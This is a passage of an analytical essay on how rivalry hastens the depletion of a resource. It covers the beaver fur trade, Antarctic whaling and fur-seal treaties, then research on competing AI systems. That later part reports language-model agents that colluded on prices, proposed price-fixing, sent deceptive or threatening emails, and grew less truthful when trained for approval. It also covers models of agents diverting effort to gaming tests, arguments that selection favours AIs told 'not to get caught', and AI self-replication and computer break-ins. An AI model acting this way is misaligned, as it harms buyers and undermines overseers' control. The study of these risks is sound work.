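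Higher prices might not have led to depletion if hunters had limited their catch. According to Carlos and Lewis, custom forbade outsiders to take furs for trade on another group's land but allowed them to kill beaver there for food. This rule protected people from starvation, but it also meant that a hunter who spared a beaver might only be leaving it for someone else. *Myths of the Ecological Whitemen* (Feit, 2007) discusses an old Cree man's account of the problem from the 1790s, after Montreal merchants had replaced the French. The man blamed his own people's desire for trade goods, but he also said that "strangers now run over our country with their iron traps" and predicted that everyone would soon be poor.

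The hunters benefited at first from the rivalry between buyers because they could play the two sides off against each other. From the late 1730s they spent a growing share of their earnings on luxuries, but the rivalry that helped them harmed the beaver.

Three posts are a small sample, and Churchill may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the French. Some of the decline at York may also reflect pelts that went to French traders, whose records are much poorer. But all three posts sold into the same rising European market, so demand alone is a less likely explanation, and the comparison is fairly good evidence that competition increased the harm.

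### What the company did without its main rival

Britain took over French Canada in 1763, but competition for furs soon returned. Montreal merchants formed the North West Company, which fought the Hudson's Bay Company until the two merged in 1821 under the Hudson's Bay name. If rivalry had been the only cause of the beaver's decline, the beaver should have recovered after the merger.

The merged company did try to protect the beavers. Feit reports that George Simpson, who governed its operations in the region, discouraged killing young beavers, or any beavers in summer, when their fur was thin. He restricted the supply of steel traps and told traders in badly depleted areas to limit the number of pelts they bought. He also encouraged families to keep to their own hunting territories, so that those who spared some beavers could expect to benefit. Some Native hunters had organised their land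 this way for decades, and in 1824 hunters at one post told a trader that sparing young beavers was "perfectly accordant with their own Ideas".

These measures had little success until the second half of the century. Local managers often bought more than their limits because smaller purchases meant smaller profits to report. Independent traders and trappers, including some the company had dismissed after the merger, still worked in many areas. According to a historian quoted by the University of Washington, the more basic problem was that the company depended on selling furs and had to expand into new grounds when its old ones declined, so its attempts at conservation could not succeed.

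Simpson also applied the policy only where he felt secure. Where competitors remained, the company kept buying as many pelts as it could get and sometimes supplied equipment to help trappers strip an area. It had more capital than the small traders and could survive the lean years that would drive them out.

### The Snake River country

The company took this strategy furthest in the Snake River basin, in and around what is now Idaho. Britain and the United States both claimed the wider region, and in 1818 they agreed to leave it open to people from either country. The company expected to eventually lose the land south of the Columbia River. It cared more about New Caledonia, a district farther north in present-day British Columbia, where beaver were still plentiful.

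In *“Ruining” the Rivers in the Snake Country* (2003), the historian Jennifer Ott explains how the Hudson's Bay Company tried to create a "fur desert" that American trappers would find too poor to cross. George Simpson, the company's governor, wrote in his journal that the country was rich in beaver, "which for political reasons we should endeavor to destroy as fast as possible".

From 1824, Peter Skene Ogden led large parties of trappers on long circuits through the basin. Most of the trappers earned more if they brought in more pelts, so they had no reason to leave any beavers behind. Ogden's journals record stream after stream as "ruined", meaning that his party had finished clearing it of beavers. One spring his trappers killed more than fifty females within a few days, each carrying about four young. Ogden saw that this was wasteful, and wrote that if the company had held the country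 more securely, it would have done better to trap only in autumn.

Ott (1997), in *Clearing the Country*, estimates that the company took about 35,000 beavers from the region between 1823 and 1841. The catch fell from 4,500 in 1823-24 to about 665 a year by 1834. A party led by Ogden's successor, John Work, recorded no beavers between late October 1830 and early April 1831. A drier climate, fires and disease may have made it harder for the beavers to recover.

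American trappers were also clearing beavers from some of the same streams for profit. Both sides therefore reduced beaver numbers, although only the company aimed to make beavers scarce. Other species probably suffered too. Ott uses modern studies of beaver dams to infer that without the dams, water ran faster, eroded the banks and left less wet ground for plants and animals.

The policy helped keep American trappers out of New Caledonia. In 1841 Simpson still refused to let the Snake River beaver recover, because that would have attracted American trappers. But the policy did nothing to stop American settlers, who came for land. In 1846 Britain and the United States drew the border at the 49th parallel, and the company lost even the country just north of the Columbia that it had hoped to keep.

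The destruction of beaver on the Snake River is the clearest case in the fur trade of rivalry worsening the loss of a species. The same governor was trying to restore beaver elsewhere, and Ott argues that a fur desert would have made no sense where the company had no competitors. In the earlier example of armies in a forest, fighting left less time for cutting wood, but here the company fought by destroying the beaver. It did so mainly because it expected to lose the land, though, and an owner who expected to lose it for a reason other than rivalry might also have taken all he could.

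### Whaling under a shared limit

Antarctic whaling went from tight regulation to open competition and back to partial regulation within about twenty years. In the early twentieth century, most whaling there took place near islands that Britain controlled. Holt recounts in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* that Britain limited the number of licences, banned the killing of calves and their mothers, and required whalers to use the whole carcass. In 1925, Norwegian companies introduced factory ships with a ramp for hauling whales aboard, so they could work on the open sea without British licences.

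In the 1927/28 season, 17 factory ships and their catcher boats killed about 14,000 whales. Three years later, 41 factory ships and their boats killed more than 40,000. They produced so much oil that the price collapsed, and the Norwegian fleets stayed at home the next season.

The companies then agreed to limit their catches, mainly to support the price. They counted whales in blue-whale units, with one blue whale equal to two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. These ratios roughly matched how much oil each species yields. The limit was 18,584 units for 1932/33 and 17,074 for the next season. These agreements cut the catch by about a third from its peak.

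The truce lasted two seasons. Unilever, which both produced whale oil and dominated the market for it, broke it in the second, and Germany and Japan soon sent their own fleets. In 1937/38 the whalers killed 46,000 whales. Blue whales had become so scarce that fin whales made up more than 40 per cent of the catch. The whalers got less oil from it than from the smaller catch of 1930/31.

After the Second World War, governments took over. A 1946 convention created the International Whaling Commission and set a limit of 16,000 units a season for the whole Antarctic fleet. Three scientists had arrived at that figure without knowing how many whales there were. The convention also forbade the commission to divide the limit among countries or ships. The season opened for everyone at once and closed when the total catch approached the limit, so each fleet's share depended on how quickly it caught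 whales.

If two fleets with ten catcher boats each share a limit of 16,000 units, each gets 8,000. If one fleet doubles its boats, it gets about 10,700 and the other gets 5,300. If the other then does the same, both are back to 8,000, with twice as many boats to pay for. The whales are no worse off at this point, because the limit fixes the total. But each owner now needs a large catch to cover the cost of the boats, which gives them more reason to oppose a lower limit. Holt describes such pressure from countries that joined late and invested heavily, especially the Soviet Union.

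The commission's rules made it hard to lower the limits. A binding decision needed three-quarters of the votes, and any government that objected in time could exempt itself. The historians J. N. Tønnessen and A. O. Johnsen, whom Holt quotes, observe that the commission lowered the limit only after the fleets had shown they couldn't reach it.

| Season | Antarctic limit (blue-whale units) |
| --- | --- |
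| 1946/47 | 16,000 |
| 1956/57 | 14,500 |
| 1963/64 | 10,000 |
| 1966/67 | 3,500 |
| 1968/69 | 3,200 |
| 1969/70 | 2,700 |

By 1966/67 only three countries still had fleets there, and they had at last agreed on shares: 1,633 units for Japan, 1,067 for the Soviet Union and 800 for Norway. The agreement removed the reason to race, but the total was less than a quarter of the original limit. Norway no longer had a fleet there two seasons later, according to *International Whaling Statistics LXIV*.

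The unit itself also did harm. Hunters of a single species tend to stop when it becomes so scarce that another voyage wouldn't pay. But Antarctic whalers could cover the cost of a voyage with fin whales, and a blue whale they met along the way counted as two fin whales. Blue whales therefore remained worth killing long after they had become too rare to support an industry of their own.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to rivalry. The catch fell when the companies cooperated and rose when newcomers arrived, but other things were also changing. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Whaling* notes that the fastest large whales were almost out of hunters' reach until modern ships appeared. Even the companies' agreed limits were too high. Some people at the time wrongly believed that the whales could withstand catches of about 17,000 units a year. Cooperation would probably have slowed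 the decline without stopping it.

### Why a sole owner might also kill the last whale

In 1973 the Canadian mathematician Colin Clark showed that a species may not be safe even if one owner controls it completely. An owner who wants to maximize profit will compare the population's growth rate with the return on other investments. If the animals breed slowly, killing them all and investing the proceeds can be more profitable.

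Suppose that someone owns 100,000 whales, the most the ocean can support, and that each is worth £10,000 after the cost of catching it. A small population grows by at most 5 per cent a year. The equation for beavers, with a = 0.05, gives the sustainable catch for each number of whales the owner might keep. The last two columns add the value of that catch to the interest earned on the proceeds from the whales killed at the start.

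| Whales kept | Whales killed at once | Lasting catch per year | Yearly income at 10% interest | Yearly income at 2% interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 | £100 million | £20 million |
| 30,000 | 70,000 | 1,050 | £80.5 million | £24.5 million |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 1,250 | £62.5 million | £22.5 million |

In this simple model, the owner profits most from exterminating the whales when the interest rate is above 5 per cent, the fastest rate at which they can multiply. Extermination is therefore the most profitable choice at 10 per cent interest, while at 2 per cent the owner does best to keep 30,000 whales. Beavers breed much faster. If their population could grow by 30 per cent a year, an owner facing 10 per cent interest would keep about a third of the largest number the land could support.

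This may help explain why a single buyer was better for beavers than for some other animals. Rivalry can make a big difference to a species that a sole owner would want to keep. If the owner would exterminate the species anyway, rivalry matters much less, though it may speed up the extermination.

Extermination also has to remain profitable down to the last animal, so even a greedy owner will leave the last few whales alone if they are too expensive to find. Clark's simplest model also ignores the fall in price when a huge number are killed at once. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers the case where doubling the catch less than doubles its value. A high interest rate then makes extinction the best choice only if the population is small to begin with.

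Some species can't recover once they fall below a certain number. For these, Cropper, in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (1988), found that an owner who starts with few enough animals does best to kill them all, whatever the interest rate. So rivals might reduce a large population, which a sole owner would have kept, to a small one that wouldn't be worth rebuilding even if the rivals later merged.

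When whaling fleets compete, the interest rate hardly affects whether a captain should spare a whale. If another fleet is just as likely to catch the whale later, a captain who spares it gives up a certain £10,000 for an even chance of getting slightly more, so killing it now makes more financial sense even if money in the bank earns nothing.

### Agreements to stop

Rivals have sometimes made it worthwhile to spare animals by agreeing to share the benefits. Northern fur seals spend much of the year at sea but breed on a few islands in the North Pacific. Sealers on land could choose surplus young males, while those at sea shot whichever seals they met, including many pregnant or nursing females, and lost many of the bodies. The United States and Russia controlled the main breeding islands, while Canadian and Japanese crews did much of the hunting at sea.

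The United States and Britain, which represented Canada, took their dispute to arbitration, and in 1893 the tribunal imposed some limits on hunting at sea. These did not bind Japan, and Japanese sealers moved in. In 1911 all four governments signed a treaty that banned commercial sealing at sea, and the countries with breeding islands promised the others a share of the skins taken on land. By then the main herd had fallen to perhaps a tenth of its former size, but it grew to more than a million seals in the following decades.

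Only four countries were involved, and ending the wasteful hunt at sea would eventually give them all more skins. The catch was also easy to count on the breeding islands, so each country could tell whether it was getting its share. The seals benefited because they were worth more to all four governments alive and breeding. A species that nobody wanted to harvest would not have had that protection.

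In 1938 the United States proposed rules for Antarctic whaling based partly on the sealing agreement. They would have closed some areas to whalers and set a separate catch limit for each of the others. Norway bitterly opposed them. A deal was also harder for whales than for seals, because whales had no breeding beaches where officials could count the catch, and any country that could buy a factory ship could join the hunt. For most of the industry's history, the only inspectors on board worked for the ship's own government.

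The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, and it took effect for most countries a few years later. By then Britain and Norway had left the Antarctic, and the price of whale oil had swung wildly. Countries that gave up whaling kept their votes in the commission, and others that had never hunted whales joined because they wanted a say in how whales were treated. Most of the pressure to stop therefore came from governments with little or nothing to lose. Norway used its right to object and later resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

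Governments had been warned of the danger 53 years before the whaling moratorium, so ignorance doesn't explain the delay. In 1929 the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, a scientific body, called the industry's expansion "a real menace" to whale stocks and urged governments to take temporary measures without waiting for more research.

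## Experiments, observations and models of competing AI systems

Rival AI systems are too new to have left a record like the whaling fleets' catches, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory markets, simulated audiences and mathematical models. Nearly all the rivals in the experiments are language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, and each acts on behalf of a firm or as the firm itself. People chose the models' goals and could switch the models off. The studies examine whether customers, voters and readers do better or worse when firms set such models against each other. None tests systems that gather resources and act independently of people, as the companies do late in Critch's production web.

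### Training models to win people over

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether language models become less honest as they learn to please an audience. (Moloch is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for competition that leaves everyone worse off.) They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

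For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model but with different biographies, read both and chose one. In the simpler of two training methods, the researchers trained the model to imitate the version that the majority preferred and threw the other away. The second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience would think of each version. El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on new items, 1,024 for each task, and used a more capable model, GPT-4o, to look for false or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

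| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False content before training | False content after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

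Both models' campaign statements also contained more populist rhetoric, and their posts encouraged unsafe behaviour more often. Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model's pitch described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention, and one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

The paper's headline percentages make the changes look larger than they were. The 188.6 per cent rise in social media disinformation was an increase from 17 false posts in 1,024 to 49. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about nine to thirteen, and its sales barely increased. The abstract also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in election disinformation, but in the paper's tables the first figure belongs to Llama and the second to Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points with the same training.

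El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, whose members were described by age, income and education level instead of biographies. Averaged over both models and both methods, populism rose by 19 per cent and misleading sales claims by 18 per cent. Election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6 per cent. The findings on populism and sales are therefore firmer than the rest. In a test with real people, 56 per cent of choices favoured the trained Llama's product descriptions, so the gain in appeal extended beyond the simulation. No independent group appears to have repeated the study.

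As evidence about rivalry, the experiment has the same weakness as the evidence from prehistoric hunting. Both versions of each message came from the same model, so the experiment measures the effect of training for approval. Competition gives firms a strong reason to train their models that way, but a monopolist that did so would get the same result.

*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) comes closer to comparing one competitor's effort with everyone's. It studied AI systems that recommend products, which tend to favour well-known brands. A lesser-known brand could beat the famous one by adding authoritative language to its description, such as invented clinical evidence. This helped as much as an extra 0.17 points in the product's rating. When every brand used persuasive language, the recommender favoured the famous one again. The brands' efforts cancelled out, but shoppers were left with more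 sales language to read.

### Machine-written text on the web

AI companies competing to sell chatbots also fill the web with machine-written pages as a by-product. All their models add to the same pool of text, and most readers can't tell which company's model wrote a page.

Researchers measure this text in two ways. One is to run a detector on each document. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, used two detectors, set to flag only 1 per cent of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, a forerunner of ChatGPT. At that setting, the detectors flagged more than 5 per cent of new English articles. The flagged articles were usually of lower quality, and many promoted their subject or took one side of a controversy.

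The other way is to estimate the machine-written share of a whole collection without judging any single document. Language models use some words more often than people do, so a collection's word frequencies suggest how much of it the models wrote. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to text from up to late 2024 and estimated that language models had written or heavily edited about 18 per cent of the text in consumer complaints about financial companies and up to 24 per cent in corporate press releases. Both studies are now two or more model generations old, and careful editing can hide machine-written text from either method, so today's shares may well be higher.

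Some of the harm falls on volunteers who check Wikipedia articles and on readers who rely on poor ones. But someone who struggles to write a formal letter can now complain to a bank in good English, and the companies that sell the models benefit too.

The build-up of AI-generated text on the web could also harm AI companies, because they train new models on web text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that when each generation of models is trained on the previous generation's output, the models lose rare information and eventually produce nonsense. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that the damage stays limited if the original human text remains in the training data. Companies therefore have a reason to filter their training data, but filtering leaves the AI-generated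 text on the web for everyone else.

These measurements can't separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of the technology itself. Competition has probably increased the amount of text by keeping chatbots cheap or free, but a single company with as many users might have added just as much.

### What buyers pay when models set the prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes pricing experiments in which two language models each ran a firm selling a similar product that cost 1 to make. In each of 300 rounds, each model chose a price, then saw the other's price and its own sales and profit. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the competitor being a machine. The models couldn't communicate, but each wrote notes for its own use in the next round.

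Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, puts the competitive price in this market at about 1.47 and the monopoly price at about 1.93. At the competitive price, neither firm could gain by changing its price alone. The monopoly price would give the two firms the largest joint profit.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions for GPT-4. One set reminded the models that lower prices usually increase sales volume, and the average price in the last 50 rounds was 1.69. The other set only stressed profit again, and prices were higher, in some runs above the monopoly level. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the runs using the second set with the much newer GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79.

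The experiment's demand formula shows what such prices would mean for buyers. If both firms charge p, the fraction of potential buyers who buy from either is

2x / (2x + 1), where x = e^(4(2 - p))

| Price charged by both firms | Buyers out of every 100 | Joint profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.47 (competitive) | 94 | 44 |
| 1.69 (GPT-4, reminded that low prices sell) | 87 | 60 |
| 1.79 (GPT-5.2) | 82 | 65 |
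| 1.93 (monopoly) | 73 | 67 |

At GPT-5.2's average price, those who buy pay 22 per cent more than the competitive price, and another 12 in every 100 go without.

The danger for buyers is that sellers will stop competing, because sellers compete by lowering prices. Whaling was different, since rival whalers did more damage than whalers who cooperated. Two sellers did less harm than a monopoly, but their price of 1.79 closed less than a third of the gap between the monopoly price and the competitive one.

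One possible reason appears in the models' notes, some of which mentioned wanting to avoid a price war. To test this, Fish and colleagues reset the market to earlier rounds and replaced a model's notes with a sentence of that kind. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, whereas sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by 0.038. The effects were small, about 5 per cent of the monopoly's markup, but they show that the notes influenced the prices.

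### Does variety among the sellers help?

The high prices persisted when Fish and colleagues made demand unpredictable, gave one firm a better product or gave the two models different instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that differences between sellers had larger effects. Their sellers used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. Two sellers instructed to consider long-run profit charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price.

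| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one simpler learning program | 2% or 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

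An impatient seller is tempted to undercut, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish undercutting. A difference in size didn't have this effect, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. The simpler program kept prices low whether it had stopped learning (2 per cent) or continued to learn (8 per cent).

Lee's study gives less reason to rely on a variety of models to prevent collusion. It tested 11 combinations of inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in a market with four sellers, running each combination 20 times. When all four sellers were copies of the same model, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from charging monopoly prices with Anthropic's Claude, 72 per cent with Google's Gemini and 24 per cent with DeepSeek. Overall, mixed markets were no more competitive than single-model markets.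 Adding Gemini tended to make a market more collusive, and adding Claude tended to make it less so. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

Competition can harm outsiders without benefiting any of the competitors. When four copies of OpenAI's model competed as sellers, their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, so they lost customers and captured none of the extra profit, while the remaining customers paid more.

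The two follow-ups used different models and instructions, so neither refutes the other, and both confirm that language models can keep prices high without any agreement. Lee also cites some evidence from real markets in research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did. That software predates today's language models.

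When AI sellers can communicate, some propose price-fixing openly. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulation in which models run competing vending machines for a year. Each model starts with $500, draws on the same pool of customers as the others and can email the other models. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to Gemini 3 Pro that they charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The instructions had neither encouraged nor forbidden this.

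Li and colleagues used a language model to classify 2,583 such emails and checked factual claims against the simulation's records. They classed 12.6 per cent of the emails as false, manipulative, collusive or threatening, and most of these contained false claims. The odds of a seller sending one of these emails were 1.65 times higher when replying to another one, and 1.58 times higher when the sender was low on stock. Models that made more money were no more likely to send them. Most of the deception targeted other sellers, so this is better evidence of how the contestants treat each other than of harm to customers.

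Firms that are not rivals can also harm buyers together. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which shopping platforms and the sellers on them separately learned to exploit the biases of buyers' AI shopping assistants. The two groups' strategies reinforced each other and left buyers worse off, although nobody had made an agreement.

### When competition can replace alignment

Competition can also work in people's favour. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user can sometimes do nearly as well with several misaligned AI models as with one that shares the user's goals completely. Its example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by different drug companies. Each model favours its sponsor's drug but otherwise aims to make the patient well, so the biases cancel if every company has a model.

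In general, the user's interests must lie close to a weighted average of the providers' interests. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the state of the world is y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the values that the k providers place on the same outcome. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

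|w₁U₁(a, y) + ... + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c - u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The number ε (epsilon) is the largest error in the match. In the simplest version of the theorem, each provider commits to a model, and the user tries them all and picks the one that serves her best. Whenever no provider can do better by changing its model while the others keep theirs (an equilibrium), the user's expected value is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would give her.

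The proof starts from the assumption that the user is doing worse than that. Any provider could then win her over by offering the model that a perfectly aligned provider would offer. If none of them does, each must value the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one, and the same holds for any weighted average of their values. But one such average matches the user's values to within ε, so she can't be more than 2ε worse off than she would be with the aligned model.

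As an example of the condition, suppose a doctor consults two models about one drug. Each model's provider values treatment at its true net benefit to the patient plus a fixed bias. The first provider sells the drug and has a bias of +2. The second belongs to an insurer that would have to pay for the drug and has a bias of -2. With equal weights, the biases average to zero. If the drug would do a patient 0.5 units of net harm, the first provider values treatment at +1.5 and the second at -2.5. The average is -0.5, which matches the true net benefit, and the insurer has a reason to offer a model that warns the doctor. If the drug would do 0.5 units of net good, the seller has a reason to offer a model that recommends it.

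Now suppose that both providers profit from the drug, with biases of +2 and +1. Every weighted average of these lies between +1 and +2, above the user's bias of 0. For the patient whom the drug would harm by 0.5, the providers value treatment at +1.5 and +0.5. Both want the doctor to prescribe it, so neither gains by warning her. The second provider would oppose the prescription only if the harm were greater than 1.

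Competition protects the patient from the more biased provider but not from the bias both providers share. The patient is no better off than with the less biased provider alone, much as the resource level in Tilman's theory depends on the better competitor. The theorem gives the same limit, since the constant c can offset half of the smaller bias, which leaves ε at 0.5 and allows a loss of up to 1. Adding a third provider with a bias of +3 would change nothing, but adding one with a bias of -1 would make an average bias of zero possible again.

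The condition might also hold by chance. If every company tries to match the user's values and makes independent random errors, the errors will tend to average out. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many models would be enough. With ten possible actions, ten states of the world and values between 0 and 1, 415 models would give a 95 per cent chance that ε is no more than 0.1. Fewer may suffice in practice. But Amodei warns that AI systems share training methods and perhaps base models, which is a reason to doubt that their errors are independent, as the formula assumes.

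### Tests of the averaging condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted averages of models match people better than single models do. In one test, they created 100 versions of a language model by giving it differently worded instructions for judging 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted average had about 52 per cent less error than the best single version. For movie ratings, the reduction in error was 71 per cent with weights adding up to 1. A simple average did worse than the best single version for movie ratings, so the choice of weights matters. Weighted averages of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion polls better than any one model did.

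These results only partly support the condition. The tests measured average squared error, whereas the theorem limits the largest error. A combination that is usually close could still be badly wrong about a rare but important choice. In the ethics test, the same language model also played the user, with separate instructions.

The researchers then calculated outcomes for the user in small artificial markets with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guaranteed, and often better. Much of the improvement came from adding a second provider. These providers were tables of numbers, so the calculations check the theory but don't show how real companies would behave.

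Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the theory relies on strong assumptions about providers and users. The providers must find an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute, and the user must know how to get the most out of each model and draw the right conclusions from its answers. The theory also assumes that all users have the same interests.

The theorem protects the user because the providers need to influence her decision, and she can reject a model that serves her badly. Bystanders, such as people who live beside a data centre, have no such choice if all the providers want more electricity. The theorem could apply to them only if someone who shared their interests made the decision. Even then, if every provider is biased towards using more electricity, no weighted average will remove the bias.

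### Market prices as a restraint on AI agents

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), the economist Gabor Pinter asks whether ordinary market prices would restrain AI agents that waste their owners' resources. In the model, many small firms each give an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without doing the work they are meant to measure. The owner knows the agent's goals but can't control how it divides the capacity.

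The agent cares about the firm's profit and about its score on the unauthorised task. It diverts an amount b, at which one more unit would gain as much in score as it would lose in expected profit:

m × (marginal profit from useful work) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

Here m is the fraction of profit the firm expects to keep after a possible disaster, ψ (psi) measures how much the agent values its score, and b₀ affects how quickly extra diversion loses its appeal.

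Prices restrain the agents because useful AI work and human labour complement each other. If agents everywhere divert more capacity from useful work, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. This restraint depends on the agents caring about profit.

The possible disaster has the opposite effect. Pinter assumes that the more capacity agents divert in total, the more likely a shared disaster is to destroy part of the economy's output. The loss would reduce profits but not the agents' scores, so a greater risk makes useful work less attractive.

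Suppose that ψ = 2, b₀ = 1 and the marginal profit is 1. With no risk of disaster, m is 1 and each agent diverts 1 unit. With a 50 per cent chance of losing 40 per cent of output, m falls to 0.8 and each agent diverts 1.5 units. Cheaper labour would then have to raise the marginal profit to 1.25 to bring diversion back to 1 unit.

Depending on which effect is stronger, the same economy can settle at a low or high level of diversion. In the second case, high diversion makes disaster likely, which in turn leads the agents to divert a lot. Each firm is too small to change the risk by itself, so firms may also install more AI capacity than is good for people overall. Competition doesn't correct this, because a firm that installed less would bear the whole cost and get only a tiny part of the benefit. But the result doesn't always hold. In an example with two industries, expanding AI in one makes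 the other's product scarce and valuable enough to reduce total diversion.

Lacking data on how strongly real AI agents are drawn to unauthorised tasks, Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values. The models' central estimates gave a single outcome with fairly little diversion, but their pessimistic scenarios gave much larger losses. Because these values are AI systems' opinions about AI systems, they are weak evidence about how well markets would cope.

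Pinter also considers what would happen if one AI system controlled the agents at many firms. Unlike a separate agent, it would take into account that diversion lowers its firms' wage bills, which is a reason to divert more, and that diversion makes a disaster more likely, which is a reason to divert less. Putting more firms under one controller can therefore increase or reduce the harm, depending on which reason is stronger.

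## Does the comparison hold for AI systems and humanity?

Nobody has yet observed rival AI systems competing for energy and materials with no people in charge. Whether ecology is a guide to such a contest depends on what would shape the AIs' behaviour and on how people differ from microbes, native ants and beavers.

The analogy needs a reason why AI systems with different goals would all change their surroundings in the same direction, and the usual one is instrumental convergence. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks natural selection deserves more attention. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he writes that selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, while instrumental convergence rests on disputed assumptions about how intelligence and motives are linked.

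### Would competition breed selfish AI systems?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between countries will shape AI systems much as competition shaped animals. It uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Web browsers meet all three without anything like biological reproduction. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer for browsers such as Google Chrome, and Microsoft's current browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

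Suppose two companies each put an AI agent in charge of marketing. One tells its agent not to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has all the first one's options and some extra ones, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. The same pressure favours companies that stop paying people to check their AIs' work. Hendrycks calls the resulting AIs selfish, meaning that their behaviour helps them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend it to. One careful developer couldn't prevent this, because less careful developers' AIs would outcompete its own.

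In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but note that dog breeding does too. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and in many breeds they have rejected the aggressive ones, so selection has produced meekness. Companies likewise decide which AI models to release, copy or retire, and they have reasons to weed out deceitful ones.

Boudry and Friederich don't think commercial competition has to make domesticated AI dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers care about safety. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am that contributed to its bankruptcy. They don't claim that domesticated AI would always be safe, since an army could breed it to kill. They also accept that if AIs began to copy themselves without supervision, or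 "go feral", selection could make them as dangerous as Hendrycks fears.

The airline example applies less well to bystanders. Passengers can choose another airline, and they suffer if the plane crashes. People who live under the flight path aren't customers, so competition gives an airline little reason to spare them the noise. The example of domestic animals has the same limit. Cattle are docile towards farmers, but wild animals lose their habitat to pasture, and Boudry and Friederich themselves note that people and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of mammals by weight. Domestication is a good answer to the fear that AIs will turn on their owners, but a much weaker answer to the fear that they will harm people who are neither owners nor customers.

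### Breeding and escape

The argument resumed in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where people control which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection happens in the open without human control. They fear that breeder scenarios could turn into ecosystem ones. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports their warning that an AI that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert resources people need to survive.

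In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes several objections to comparing AI with domestic animals. One is that farmers selected animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which made no difference to how easily people could control them, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the advantage that has let us control animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

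Chess programs are a weak comparison because they do one narrow task and can't act outside the game. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. These results show that AI systems can reproduce, but an ecosystem scenario also requires the copies to survive, vary and compete for many generations while nobody manages to select against the harmful ones.

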